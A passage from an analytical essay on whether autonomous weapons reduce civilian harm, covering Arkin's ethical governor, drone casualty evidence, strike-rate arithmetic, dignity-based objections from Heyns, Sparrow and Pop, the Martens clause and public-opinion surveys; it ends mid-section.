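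Lewis reports that after the insurgency began in Iraq, American forces harmed civilians mainly at checkpoints and around convoys, when soldiers fired at vehicles that seemed to threaten them. Soldiers who wait to see what a driver does risk being killed, but an army that has a robot wait instead risks losing only the machine. *Automating the Kill Chain*, a newsletter essay on military robots, similarly argues that a commander can order robotic ground vehicles to hold fire in doubtful cases because she would rather lose a few $300,000 vehicles than soldiers.

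The best part of Arkin's argument is that a robot can wait longer than a soldier before firing, because it doesn't have to protect itself. Using robots also protects the army's own troops. But these benefits come from taking people out of danger, which doesn't require software to choose the target. A soldier operating a gun by remote control from a bunker can wait just as long. The benefit of waiting is also smaller for a machine that protects people, since they may die if it waits.

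### Why better weapons did not mean fewer mistakes

Armed drones already have several of the advantages that Arkin expects from autonomous machines. They carry good cameras and accurate missiles, have plenty of time to watch, and have no crew on board. Yet Lewis found that in Afghanistan the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft. According to the blog emptywheel, which quotes the Guardian, Lewis used classified data on strikes from mid-2010 to mid-2011.

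Lewis blames a complicated command structure, poor information sharing, and overconfidence. The drones seemed so safe that forces adopted inadequate procedures for using them. He limits the finding to that period and setting, and part of the gap may reflect differences in the missions. But the drone operators did much worse in the closest thing available to a test of whether unthreatened operators with precise weapons harm fewer civilians.

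Precision saves lives when the target is right, because a more accurate bomb can be smaller and is less likely to hit the house next door. It doesn't help when the target is wrong, as Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. In August 2021, an American drone in Kabul killed ten civilians when it struck the car of an aid worker whom the military had mistaken for a terrorist. The missile hit the car it was aimed at, so a more accurate one wouldn't have prevented the deaths. Better cameras might have, since the Air Force's inspector general partly blamed a lack of high-resolution video, as Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*.

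### The ethical governor

Arkin's proposal for making a machine follow the law is a program called the ethical governor. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor stands between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons, and it can block the attack or change how the machine carries it out. His laboratory built a prototype for a simulated drone, which works as follows:

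1. Before anything else, a person must have authorised lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it.
2. The drone identifies a possible target and estimates how certain the identification is. If the certainty is below a minimum that people set before the mission, the drone doesn't fire, though it can move to get a better view.
3. The governor turns sensor readings and map data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital", and compares them with a list of prohibitions. A single violation blocks the attack.
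4. It then checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, it holds fire, even though nothing forbids the attack.
5. It takes the most effective weapon and tries different release positions, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm.
6. It compares that harm with a limit that depends on the target's importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no collateral damage, and one rated 5 justifies a high level. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon will do, it blocks the attack.

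In one simulation, the drone finds enemy troops at a funeral. They are inside the kill zone, but the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor permits the attack after finding a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

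The design is cautious in that it holds fire by default. It also makes the rules explicit, so lawyers can read and debate them before the mission. But the governor can use only the information that people and other programs supply. That information must include who is a fighter, how reliable that identification is, where the hospitals are, how many civilians are nearby, and how much the target matters. Both simulations begin after the drone has correctly identified the enemy, so they don't test identification, which soldiers got wrong in Kunar and Uruzgan.

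If the governor had relied on the American targeting records for Minab, which still listed the school as a military site, it would not have applied the prohibition on attacking schools and would have greatly underestimated civilian deaths. The program could have approved the strike even if it had followed every step correctly.

The governor blocked the attack on the funeral because it was in a cemetery, whereas a person might refuse to attack because some of the mourners are probably the dead man's relatives. If the family had buried him in a field, that prohibition would not have applied, and the decision would have depended on whether the drone's sensors could tell mourners from troops.

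*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016), a philosopher's reply to Arkin, distinguishes the difficulty of machine perception from that of understanding context. Better cameras help a machine detect a rifle, but they help much less with working out that a shepherd carries it because of wolves, which requires knowledge of the place and its people. Sparrow doubts that building "ethical robots" solves this problem, but he sees more merit in confining the weapons to narrow roles.

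Lewis also recommends starting with easier settings, such as air defence and undersea warfare, where civilians are few or easy to recognise. This is sensible advice, but automation can save few civilian lives where few civilians are present. Most of the deaths that Arkin wants to prevent happen in villages, towns and at checkpoints, where following the rules depends on judgements that software makes poorly.

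Even perfect obedience to the law wouldn't guarantee less harm, because the law permits some civilian deaths and excuses honest mistakes. Lewis compares automated weapons to early self-driving cars. Schoettle and Sivak found in 2015 that these cars had about five times as many crashes as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the rules but failed to anticipate other drivers. Self-driving cars have changed since then, but automated weapons could still obey the law without reducing harm.

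No armed force is known to have put the governor into service. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use it.

### Crimes that somebody ordered

Anger and fear explain only some atrocities. At My Lai in 1968, a lieutenant ordered American soldiers to shoot Vietnamese villagers, and governments have massacred civilians as a matter of policy. Arkin's own lists of causes include unclear orders, pressure to produce a high body count, and the belief that killing civilians will help win the war. He replies that such thinking is alien to AI and that nobody should build it into a weapon. But a commander who wants villagers dead could still use a machine that feels no hatred, as long as it accepts them as targets.

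As a safeguard against this, the governor stores the rules that come from the law of war separately from the orders for a particular mission, and changing them requires two people's permission. That might stop an enraged lieutenant, but not a government that controls both permissions, or an officer who leaves the rules alone and records every man in a village as a combatant. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, but the governor wouldn't block this one, because its rules don't forbid attacking people recorded as combatants.

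Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion piece from September 2026, accepts that autonomous weapons can protect troops and increase precision, but considers their deliberate use by governments against civilians the gravest danger. Arkin's suggestion that robots could record and report crimes would help only if the recordings reached someone willing to act on them. His argument works best for a disciplined army whose commanders want to obey the law, since an obedient machine is less useful for preventing crimes when the commanders themselves are responsible for them.

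### People with better software

Arkin compares machines with soldiers, but an army that can build a machine with excellent sensors and instant access to records can also give those tools to soldiers. Suppose that out of every 100 targets, crews working alone wrongly attack 8, software alone wrongly attacks 5, and crews warned by the software wrongly attack 3. The software is then better than the crews alone, as Arkin claims, but the army should keep the crews and give them the software.

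But people sometimes overrule good advice, and if they did so often enough, assisted crews might get 6 wrong, which is worse than the software alone. A crew may also have no time to help when a missile is seconds away. An army that wants to remove people on humanitarian grounds therefore needs to compare the software's error rate with that of assisted crews as well as that of unaided soldiers.

Lewis and Ilachinski, who drew on an analysis of several thousand real incidents of civilian harm, propose software that would warn people about the mistakes they tend to make:

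- It could watch the area around a target and alert the crew when someone walks into it, because crews often fixate on the target.
- It could compare the latest pictures with those that staff used to estimate civilian harm, and point out differences such as extra cars beside a building.
- It could warn that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew started following. If the missile launcher and three other lorries drove under a bridge, this might keep the crew from bombing a timber lorry.
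- It could look for protective symbols such as a red cross or red crescent. Australia's armed forces have already tested this in field experiments.

None of these tools needs the authority to fire. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) proposes using foundation models, large AI models trained on very broad data, to search for signs of risk or past harm to civilians. The models would also work alongside human experts.

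*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an existing product of this kind, a Palantir tool that requires operators to check a chosen set of data sources for schools, hospitals and housing near a proposed target. Its value depends on those sources, as Minab showed. The article also suggests that the assurance such checks provide could, in theory, shorten approvals, which took more than 45 days for some targets in Syria in 2015. Faster approvals could increase the number of strikes, even if the tool prevents some wrongful ones.

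Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces trying to acquire technology to protect civilians. Precision weapons sometimes protect them, but forces bought those weapons to hit targets more effectively. The United States has since cut back its efforts to reduce civilian harm. CERL (2025), a centre for ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, relayed press reports in March 2025 that Defence Secretary Hegseth was moving to close the Pentagon's programme for this work, and deep staff cuts followed. If governments don't buy the modest tools that would warn a crew, it is hard to believe they want autonomous weapons mainly to save civilians.

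### A duty to use the less harmful weapon

If an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, an army that had one and didn't use it might be breaching its duty to take precautions in attack. Lewis argues more cautiously that using autonomous weapons may count as a feasible precaution if they attack the wrong people or objects less often than other weapons do.

Marguiles cites legal scholarship arguing that the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians includes trying to use new technology such as AI. The AI in that argument gives planners more information and helps them deliberate, so the argument supports a duty to use decision-support systems much more directly than a duty to let weapons choose their own targets.

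If two weapons would do the same job, the attacker should use the one that would kill fewer bystanders. But this duty applies only once someone has shown that the autonomous weapon is less harmful in the setting where the army wants to use it. It also applies to each attack separately, so it doesn't limit how many attacks an army makes.

Governments also make the humanitarian case. In 2018 the United States submitted a working paper on it to the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its examples included munitions that disarm themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians, and more accurate attacks. Much of this is possible while a person still chooses the target.

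Russia made a broader claim in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's next review conference. Its delegate said that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" and could significantly reduce negative effects under humanitarian law, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He gave no figures, and in the same speech he opposed any new restrictions on the weapons. Two months earlier, a Russian drone that nobody could call off had killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Both governments are developing military AI and have an interest in keeping the rules loose, so their statements shouldn't count as evidence, though they may be right.

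### Less harm per strike, more strikes

Suppose that automation does make each strike less harmful. The total could still rise, because:

total harm = number of strikes × average harm per strike

Automation could reduce civilian deaths per strike and still increase total deaths if it led a force to strike more often. For example, a force that carries out 100 strikes a month and kills an average of two civilians in each kills 200 civilians a month. If automation halved that average but sped up the kill chain enough for the force to carry out 300 strikes a month, 300 civilians would die each month. Officials could truthfully report that deaths per strike had halved, even though monthly deaths had risen by 50 percent.

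If the number of strikes grows by a factor of *k*, total harm falls only if the harm per strike drops below 1/*k* of its old level. With three times as many strikes, harm per strike has to fall by more than two thirds.

The extra strikes may also kill more civilians per strike than the early ones. A force that can strike only 100 targets will usually choose those it values most and is surest about, and with more capacity it will also strike targets it values less and is less sure about. Suppose strikes on the 100 best targets kill one civilian each and the next 200 strikes kill two each. The average falls from two deaths per strike to about 1.7, but total deaths rise by 150 per cent, from 200 to 500.

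This objection assumes that automation causes extra strikes. If the enemy has 300 missile launchers and the army intends to destroy them all anyway, faster software only makes the strikes happen sooner. Air strikes can also replace artillery fire, and a town might lose fewer people to 300 guided bombs than to a month of shelling. A fair count therefore has to include the deaths that the shelling would have caused.

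The objection is stronger when the software produces the list of targets. An enemy has a limited number of launchers, but a program that scores people can supply more names whenever someone lowers the minimum score, and the added names will be the doubtful ones. Not every target leads to a strike, but if target lists grow as fast as Israel's reportedly did in Gaza, the extra strikes could easily cancel out even a large improvement per strike.

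Protecting a country's own troops may also make wars more frequent. A reader of *Automating the Kill Chain* commented that voters turn against a war because of soldiers' deaths, so a government that can fight without losing soldiers may use force more often. This is plausible, though hard to measure.

### Could faster strikes shorten the war?

Defenders of automation can reply that if faster strikes win the war sooner, fewer civilians could die in total even if more die each month. Suppose the slower force kills 200 civilians a month and needs a year to win, for a total of 2,400 deaths. The faster force, which kills 300 a month, would reach that total in eight months, so it would kill fewer civilians only if it won before then.

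Including other causes of death strengthens the reply. If enemy attacks, hunger and disease kill another 200 people a month however the war is fought, 4,800 people die in the slower war. With the faster force, the combined toll is 500 a month, so it must win in less than 9.6 months for fewer people to die.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that faster strikes bring victory sooner. American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, but the fighting went on for years, and Lewis writes that civilian casualties became more of a challenge as the insurgency developed. Civilian deaths can also prolong a war. In 2009 the commander in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal, made protecting civilians a priority because he saw that civilian casualties were undermining the mission.

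Both sides in a war can automate. Russia and Ukraine both use increasingly automated drones, and their war has lasted more than four years. Nobody knows how long it would have lasted without the drones, so the example doesn't refute the claim that automation shortens wars, but it gives no reason to expect a short war between two automated armies. A faster kill chain may well shorten a war against a weak opponent that will give up once it loses its main weapons. It seems much less likely to shorten a war against an insurgency, where civilians are hardest to tell from fighters.

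### Civilian harm before and after automation

No public data can settle these questions. A proper comparison would need records of which strikes used AI, what they used it for, and how many civilians each one harmed, along with the civilian harm from similar strikes without AI. Governments keep most of this secret. Lewis could compare drones with crewed aircraft only because he had access to classified data, and even the US military can't always tell which strikes used AI. Counts of victims are also unreliable, since video that failed to show civilians before a strike may miss them again in the investigation. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study that covers American counterterrorism strikes, criticises investigators for relying too much on inadequate video.

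The best before-and-after evidence comes from a change in procedure in Afghanistan from 2009. Forces spent more time learning what normal life looked like in an area, and placed troops and snipers to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. These forces caused fewer civilian casualties over time, and Lewis found no apparent harm to their missions or increase in their own losses. Other things were changing in Afghanistan too, so the new procedures may not explain the whole decline. But the evidence makes it plausible that an army can reduce civilian harm without handing any decisions to machines.

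Separating the effect of AI from other causes would be even harder, because armed forces tend to introduce it along with new rules of engagement, new weapons or a new war. For instance, the 2026 campaign against Iran used far more AI than the air campaigns of the 1990s, but it also had different targets and a different pace, and the civilian protection teams had been cut. We could therefore learn almost nothing about the software's effect by comparing civilian deaths in that campaign with those in the earlier ones.

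The choice of targets can even reverse the result. In the invented figures below, software harms more civilians per strike than human crews do in both open country and towns. But the army follows the sensible advice to start with easy settings and gives the software mostly strikes in open country, so the software harms fewer civilians per strike overall.

| | Crews choose targets | Software chooses targets |
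|---|---|---|
| Open country | 20 strikes, 2 deaths (0.1 each) | 90 strikes, 18 deaths (0.2 each) |
| Towns | 80 strikes, 80 deaths (1.0 each) | 10 strikes, 15 deaths (1.5 each) |
| All strikes | 100 strikes, 82 deaths | 100 strikes, 33 deaths |

The bottom row makes the software look more than twice as safe. If the army relied on that row and gave the software all 80 strikes in towns, 120 people would die there instead of 80. Lewis recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people or objects. They should do so separately for each setting and type of target, and let outsiders check the records, before anyone cites the totals to argue for using autonomous weapons more widely.

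## The argument from human dignity

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would want to ban them for violating human dignity even if good records showed that they kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur, separates the question of whether machines can follow the law of war from the question of whether they should decide who dies even if they can. The second question also applies to enemy soldiers, whom the law allows an army to kill and whose deaths are not included in counts of civilian deaths.

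Dignity here means, roughly, a worth that every human being has and cannot lose. Opponents draw at least four arguments from it and often run them together. A single case helps to keep them apart. The sergeant in charge of the missile launcher is standing alone at the edge of the forest, armed and in uniform. He is a lawful target, and he dies in one of these ways:

- A sniper watches him through a telescopic sight and shoots him.
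- An officer 1,000 kilometres away fires a cruise missile at the coordinates of the clearing, without knowing who is there.
- He steps on a landmine that enemy engineers buried a month ago.
- A drone that is searching the forest for soldiers matches him to its stored description and dives.

The man dies at once whether the drone, the missile or the mine kills him, and nobody else is harmed, so any moral difference must lie in how he came to be the one who died. An objection that applies only to the drone supports a new rule for such drones. If an objection also applies to the missile or the mine, its defenders must oppose those weapons too or explain why the drone should be treated differently.

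### A machine does not know what a life is worth

The argument from understanding goes like this:

1. Only someone who can understand the value of a life may decide to end one.
2. Machines cannot understand it.
3. When an autonomous weapon picks a human target, a machine decides to end a life.
4. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons against people.

The philosopher Peter Asaro wrote in 2012 that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey collects this and many similar statements in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, says that machines can't respect the value of a life because they aren't alive.

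The sniper and the missile officer both pass this test, but the landmine fails it, since a pressure plate has even less understanding than a drone. Saying that a mine goes off without deciding anything doesn't distinguish it from the drone, whose software only compares a score with a minimum. By that standard, the drone doesn't decide anything either, and the people who set the minimum and launched the drone did. The argument seems to condemn both weapons or neither.

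Heyns asks for human deliberation at some point in the process that leads to an attack, not at every release of force. A commander who establishes that only enemy soldiers are in the forest, then sends the drone there for an hour, has arguably deliberated. Heyns would answer that she decided in advance and in the abstract. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, where the legislature decides that everyone who meets certain criteria must die and no judge may consider the individual case. The comparison is good, but it makes the wrong a matter of degree. The commander decided an hour ahead about soldiers in one forest, while the engineers who buried the mine decided a month ahead about anyone who might walk past.

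Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court's reasons included the dignity of the people on board. This case supports his argument less, because the passengers were innocent, unlike the sergeant, and a human would have made the decision.

The first premise also has a problem, because some snipers feel nothing about the people they shoot. Heyns admits that some humans lack an understanding of life's importance, but replies that machines can never have it. That is true, but it is hard to see how the sergeant benefits from other humans' understanding if the shooter lacks it.

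### The target as data

Another version is about how the weapon picks people out:

1. It is wrong to treat a person as a mere object.
2. An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a stored description, so it treats a person as a set of measurements.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons against people.

The first premise comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that human beings have an inner worth and not a price. Heyns writes that an autonomous weapon reduces its targets to the 0s and 1s of digital code and makes one victim's death indistinguishable from the next. He thinks dignity entitles each person to be treated on their own merits.

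The landmine also fails to treat the sergeant as an individual, because it detects only his weight. The missile officer has his coordinates but no picture of him. Even the sniper, who can see his face, shoots him because he belongs to the enemy's forces. The law of war lets her do so whatever he has done, and it would let her kill his unit's cook on the same basis. If dignity requires an army to judge each enemy on his own merits, it rules out most lawful killing in war.

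Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, argues in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a guest post on an ICRC blog, that if people have dignity because they can make their own choices, then any weapon that kills them against their will attacks their dignity. Pop finds nothing in this account that makes autonomous weapons worse than a missile or a gun.

Defenders can reply that using numbers to carry out a decision is different from using them to make it. The missile officer used coordinates to hit a place she had chosen. This is a fair reply, but it also permits a drone programmed to find and kill the sergeant using his photograph. Heyns notes that with this kind of face recognition, the programmer, not the machine, has identified the target. The drone would still be matching measurements of a face, but somebody would have chosen this particular man, which the missile officer never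 did. So the measurements can't be what makes the killing wrong. The objection has to be that nobody chose him, which was also true when he stepped on the mine.

### Disrespect towards an enemy

Sparrow's *Robots and respect* contains the most careful version of the argument. It builds on an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to someone must be aimed at him as a person. Under this rule, a soldier can kill if she recognises her enemy as a human being and attacks him for what makes him a combatant.

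1. An army may kill an enemy only if the killer stands in this kind of relationship to him.
2. When a weapon picks its own target, nobody decides that this man should die, so the relationship is missing.
3. The killing is therefore disrespectful, even if the target is lawful.

Sparrow then raises the main difficulty himself, which is that the argument treats the robot as the killer when it may be only a tool. In that case, the relationship that matters is between the sergeant and the officer who launched the robot. The officer doesn't know whom she will kill, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile or lays a mine. Sparrow points out that the comparison could equally make us more uneasy about missiles and mines. He adds that the more advocates of these weapons praise their ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to call them mere tools.

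He therefore falls back on a premise about custom:

1. What counts as respect depends partly on what people generally regard as respectful.
2. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin.
3. Doing so therefore expresses disrespect for him.

Sparrow draws an analogy with the treatment of corpses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as mutilation varies between societies. Sparrow accepts that this gives a ban a weaker foundation than critics of the weapons have sometimes claimed, but he considers it strong enough.

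An argument from custom can object to drones but not to snipers or cruise missiles, because people are used to those, but people can get used to new weapons too. Many officers once thought it dishonourable to shoot a man who couldn't see his killer, and few would now say that a sniper insults the soldier he shoots.

*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, published in the same journal, calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. It adds that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, using autonomous weapons instead would be consistent with respect if they would probably kill fewer civilians. That seems right for the civilians, but it doesn't show any respect for the sergeant, whom Sparrow was writing about.

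### Nobody to appeal to

The last version is about mercy:

1. A person whom the enemy is about to kill should keep some chance, however small, that a human being will spare him.
2. A machine can't be moved to spare anyone.
3. It is therefore wrong to leave the killing to a machine.

The law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but rarely requires it, and sometimes they hold back. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a badly damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. He could have shot it down and earned a medal, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns argues that, at present, an attack must be lawful and a person must also judge it warranted in the particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the need for that judgement. If they attack whenever the law allows, they will kill people whom a soldier would have spared.

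The sniper might lower her rifle if she sees the sergeant open a letter from home. Nothing he does will affect a mine that is already in the ground, and the missile officer can't see him. On this version of the argument, three of the four killings are therefore wrong. Heyns concedes that people under attack in modern war often have no real chance to appeal to anyone, but he says the hope of doing so has never disappeared completely, as it would with autonomous weapons. His reply compares a single weapon with war as a whole. An army that owns such drones may still have snipers, and one that fought only with cruise missiles and mines would offer its enemies no more hope than the drone does.

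The argument also includes soldiers' mercy but omits their cruelty. A soldier who can spare a wounded man can also kill him out of hatred, which is the behaviour Arkin wants to eliminate. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* asks whether dehumanising war would be so bad if it reduced cruelty and pain. Nobody knows how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill, so we can't say whether their mercy outweighs their cruelty.

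### Which killings each version condemns

The table uses the argument from custom for Sparrow, since he ends up relying on it.

| Version | Sniper | Cruise missile | Landmine | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The killer can't understand the value of a life | Allowed | Allowed | Condemned | Condemned |
| The victim is only data | Allowed | Doubtful | Condemned | Condemned |
| People generally see it as disrespectful | Allowed | Allowed | Doubtful | Condemned, if they do |
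| The victim has no chance of mercy | Allowed | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned |

Defenders of the dignity argument can accept that it also condemns landmines. Most states have already banned mines that target people, though mainly because the mines go on killing civilians for years, and a ban on autonomous weapons would then extend an existing rule. It is harder for defenders to accept that the argument also condemns cruise missiles, because few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban those too.

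The ICRC's ethical case is narrower. In its 2021 position, it objected to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software, and gave this as one reason to rule out autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would not cover a munition that searches for launchers. But if the sergeant is sitting in the launcher's cab, the munition kills him too, without the software ever detecting him. Heyns thinks such incidental victims are even more clearly reduced to objects. If he is right, there is no obvious reason to limit the dignity argument to weapons that target people.

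Heyns also worries about the dignity of the people on the side that uses the weapons. He thinks dignity includes making moral choices and answering for them, and that citizens give up some of that when software kills in their name. But he accepts that autonomous weapons under meaningful human control might even increase people's control over the results of their actions.

### Whether the means matter to the dead

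A common objection is that the sergeant dies whichever weapon hits him. The drone and the missile may carry the same explosive, so even his wounds could be the same.

Heyns replies that people care about how a life ends and distinguish good deaths from bad ones. The law forbids certain methods of execution, such as stoning, and protects the dignity of the dead. But he admits in a footnote that the comparison with executions is imperfect, because those methods differ in how the person dies, whereas here the only difference is who or what decided to kill. Sparrow's example of corpses works better. It shows that we can wrong a person without causing him pain, but not that the drone does so.

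Heyns also argues that people's dignity is affected when they know a machine might one day select them as targets. This would explain how the means of killing can matter even if it makes no difference to the dead. But people who hear a drone overhead usually can't tell whether it has a pilot, so much of their fear would be the same either way.

Another objection concerns people whom soldiers kill by mistake. Suppose a soldier carelessly shoots the farmer from the nearby farmhouse, whom she would have recognised as a farmer if she had looked. A drone that made the same mistake would have been unable to recognise him as a person at all. The farmer's family could reasonably think that the soldier wronged him at least as much as the drone would have. Heyns's own examples of treating people as objects are slavery, rape and massacre, all of which people have inflicted on each other without using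 software.

Sharkey supports a ban and takes a position between defenders of the dignity argument and its critics, among whom she lists the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and Pop. She concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. Defenders can rightly answer that one wrong doesn't excuse another, but they still need a further reason to ban autonomous weapons and not the others.

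### Whether dignity is too vague

Pop mainly objects that opponents of autonomous weapons rarely say what they mean by dignity. She sets out two philosophical accounts of dignity and argues that neither supports their case. On one account, dignity is an inner worth based on our capacity to choose, in which case every weapon violates it.

On the other account, dignity is a high rank. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that modern societies have extended to everyone the respect they once reserved for nobles. Being killed by something of lower rank, such as a machine, might then be an insult. Pop replies that animals, bacteria and viruses also rank below us, and it would be odd to say that a virus violates its victim's dignity. Opponents would also have to explain why an intelligent machine ranks lower, without assuming that humans come first. She advises them to stop using the word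 "dignity" until they agree on its meaning.

Her point about viruses is weaker than it looks, because nobody sends the flu to kill people. If a government released a virus for that purpose, we might well say that the government had treated its victims with contempt. Waldron's account could work in the same way if the insult comes from the officer who sends a machine to kill.

The law also uses other vague terms, such as proportionality. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly protects dignity, and Heyns relies on it. Chengeta, in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, argues against scholars who want to exclude the related idea of "humanity" as too vague. He traces the African notion of *ubuntu*, often summed up as "I am because we are", back to precolonial Zimbabwe, and describes how its counterpart, humanity, has influenced human rights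 law, the law of war and criminal law.

A treaty wouldn't need to define dignity. It could ban weapons that select and attack people without further human intervention, with dignity as one of the reasons for the ban. Pop's complaint weakens the argument for a treaty more than it weakens the treaty itself, because supporters of the dignity argument have offered very little to persuade negotiators who don't share the intuition.

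### Why some opponents put dignity first

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* that the case for a ban should rest primarily on dignity. Legal objections, such as the claim that machines can't tell civilians from fighters, depend on the current state of the technology and may no longer hold as it improves. If campaigners won support for a ban by pointing out that a weapon misidentifies 30 per cent of its targets, they would lose that argument once its makers reduced the rate to 1 per cent. The objection from dignity would be as strong as before.

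Sharkey gives nearly the opposite advice. She would combine several kinds of objection, including the risk that such weapons make wars more likely, rather than rely on dignity alone. The disagreement is partly about the future of the technology. Heyns expects machines to comply with the targeting rules in more and more cases, but Sharkey doubts that they will ever understand people well enough to follow those rules properly, so in her view the legal objection will probably remain.

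Rosert and Sauer are right that a ban shouldn't depend on an error rate. But a lasting argument is useful only if it is also sound. The dignity argument that best distinguishes the drone from the cruise missile depends on public attitudes, which can also change, possibly faster than the technology.

### The Martens clause

Public attitudes may also matter legally. The Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens, first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899, and states included a version in the first Additional Protocol of 1977. Under the clause, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover.

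Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On a modest reading, it confirms that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies, so a new weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it. On a stronger reading, a weapon could be unlawful because it offends humanity or the public conscience. Opponents of autonomous weapons need something close to the stronger reading, and they also need evidence of what the public conscience is.

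### What people say in surveys

As evidence, Sparrow cited a survey in 2016 that had found high levels of hostility to robots with a licence to kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports milder views in a much larger survey, which the polling company Ipsos carried out in January 2026. It covered 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). One was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

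That system received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) Such lukewarm answers don't suggest that most people think the weapon's victims are treated like vermin.

There are some reasons to be cautious about the survey's results. The question mentioned a "defense system" and "enemy units", so people may have pictured a battery protecting a base rather than a drone hunting a man through a forest. An average near 4 can also come from a public split between horror and enthusiasm. And the survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose people have more experience of these technologies than almost anyone else.

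The survey also measured opposition on principle by how strongly people agreed with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed more strongly rated the autonomous weapon lower. Believing that AI benefits society went with higher ratings, and that relationship was about four times as strong. Across all six uses combined, opposition on principle made almost no difference to the ratings.

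Support also seems to depend on the enemy. Jungherr and colleagues cite research by DiGiuseppe and others that links support for autonomous and AI-enabled weapons to how people see competitors and what adversaries do. In their own data, people who worried more about the risks of AI were slightly more in favour of its military use, perhaps because they expected other countries to use it anyway. People in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who distrusted Russia were also more supportive, though only by about 0.05 points on the scale for each point of trust.

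This shift doesn't necessarily defeat the argument from the Martens clause. Conscience is supposed to restrain people even when they are frightened, so what they will accept under threat is a poor guide to it. Many of the American soldiers surveyed in Iraq in 2006 would have allowed torture to save a comrade, but that didn't make torture acceptable. The shift is a bigger problem for Sparrow's argument from custom, which depends on a settled public view that such killing is disrespectful. He could reply that people may accept a weapon as necessary and still find it degrading. The weapons survey measured what people considered appropriate, so it can't rule that out.

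### When a person approves the name

With a decision-support system, the software puts the sergeant's name on a list and an officer approves the strike. Respondents in all nine countries rated using AI to identify targets for air strikes higher than the fully autonomous weapon, so the argument from custom gives little reason to object to decision-support systems.

The complaint about treating people as data applies at least as strongly to a program that scores them by their calls, contacts and movements as it does to the drone. Such a program treats people as data more thoroughly than a camera that recognises a uniform. In *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, Jaura (2026) reports a warning from the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International that autonomous targeting can erase the individual behind the data. An officer who sees only a name and a score could also lose sight of the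 individual.

What the officer does matters a great deal under the arguments from understanding and mercy. She can understand what a life is worth, and she can refuse. But she has little chance to do either if she has hundreds of recommendations and a few seconds for each, as in the case Jaura describes. The Israeli officers who reviewed the names Lavender produced were in that position, if their disputed account is accurate.

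Defenders of the dignity argument could say that an operator's approval is enough, because a human being made the final decision. The argument would then protect the target very little, since an army could satisfy it by having someone press a button. Or they could say that the operator must actually consider the person she is about to kill. This stricter requirement would condemn many strikes that involve no autonomous weapon, but it could also permit some that do. An officer who spends an hour on a man's file and then sends an autonomous drone to find him has given his life more thought than one who approves his name in 20 seconds.

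## The argument that killing requires human judgement and a responsible person

Many opponents of autonomous weapons think that killing in war is acceptable only if a person judges whether to kill and can be held to account for judging badly. An officer who spends an hour on a man's file before deciding whether to kill him can meet both conditions. The opponents' arguments rest on law, ethics and the need for someone to blame. These arguments need separate answers, because a weapon might comply with the law and still cause deaths for which nobody is at fault.

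### Weighing without a formula

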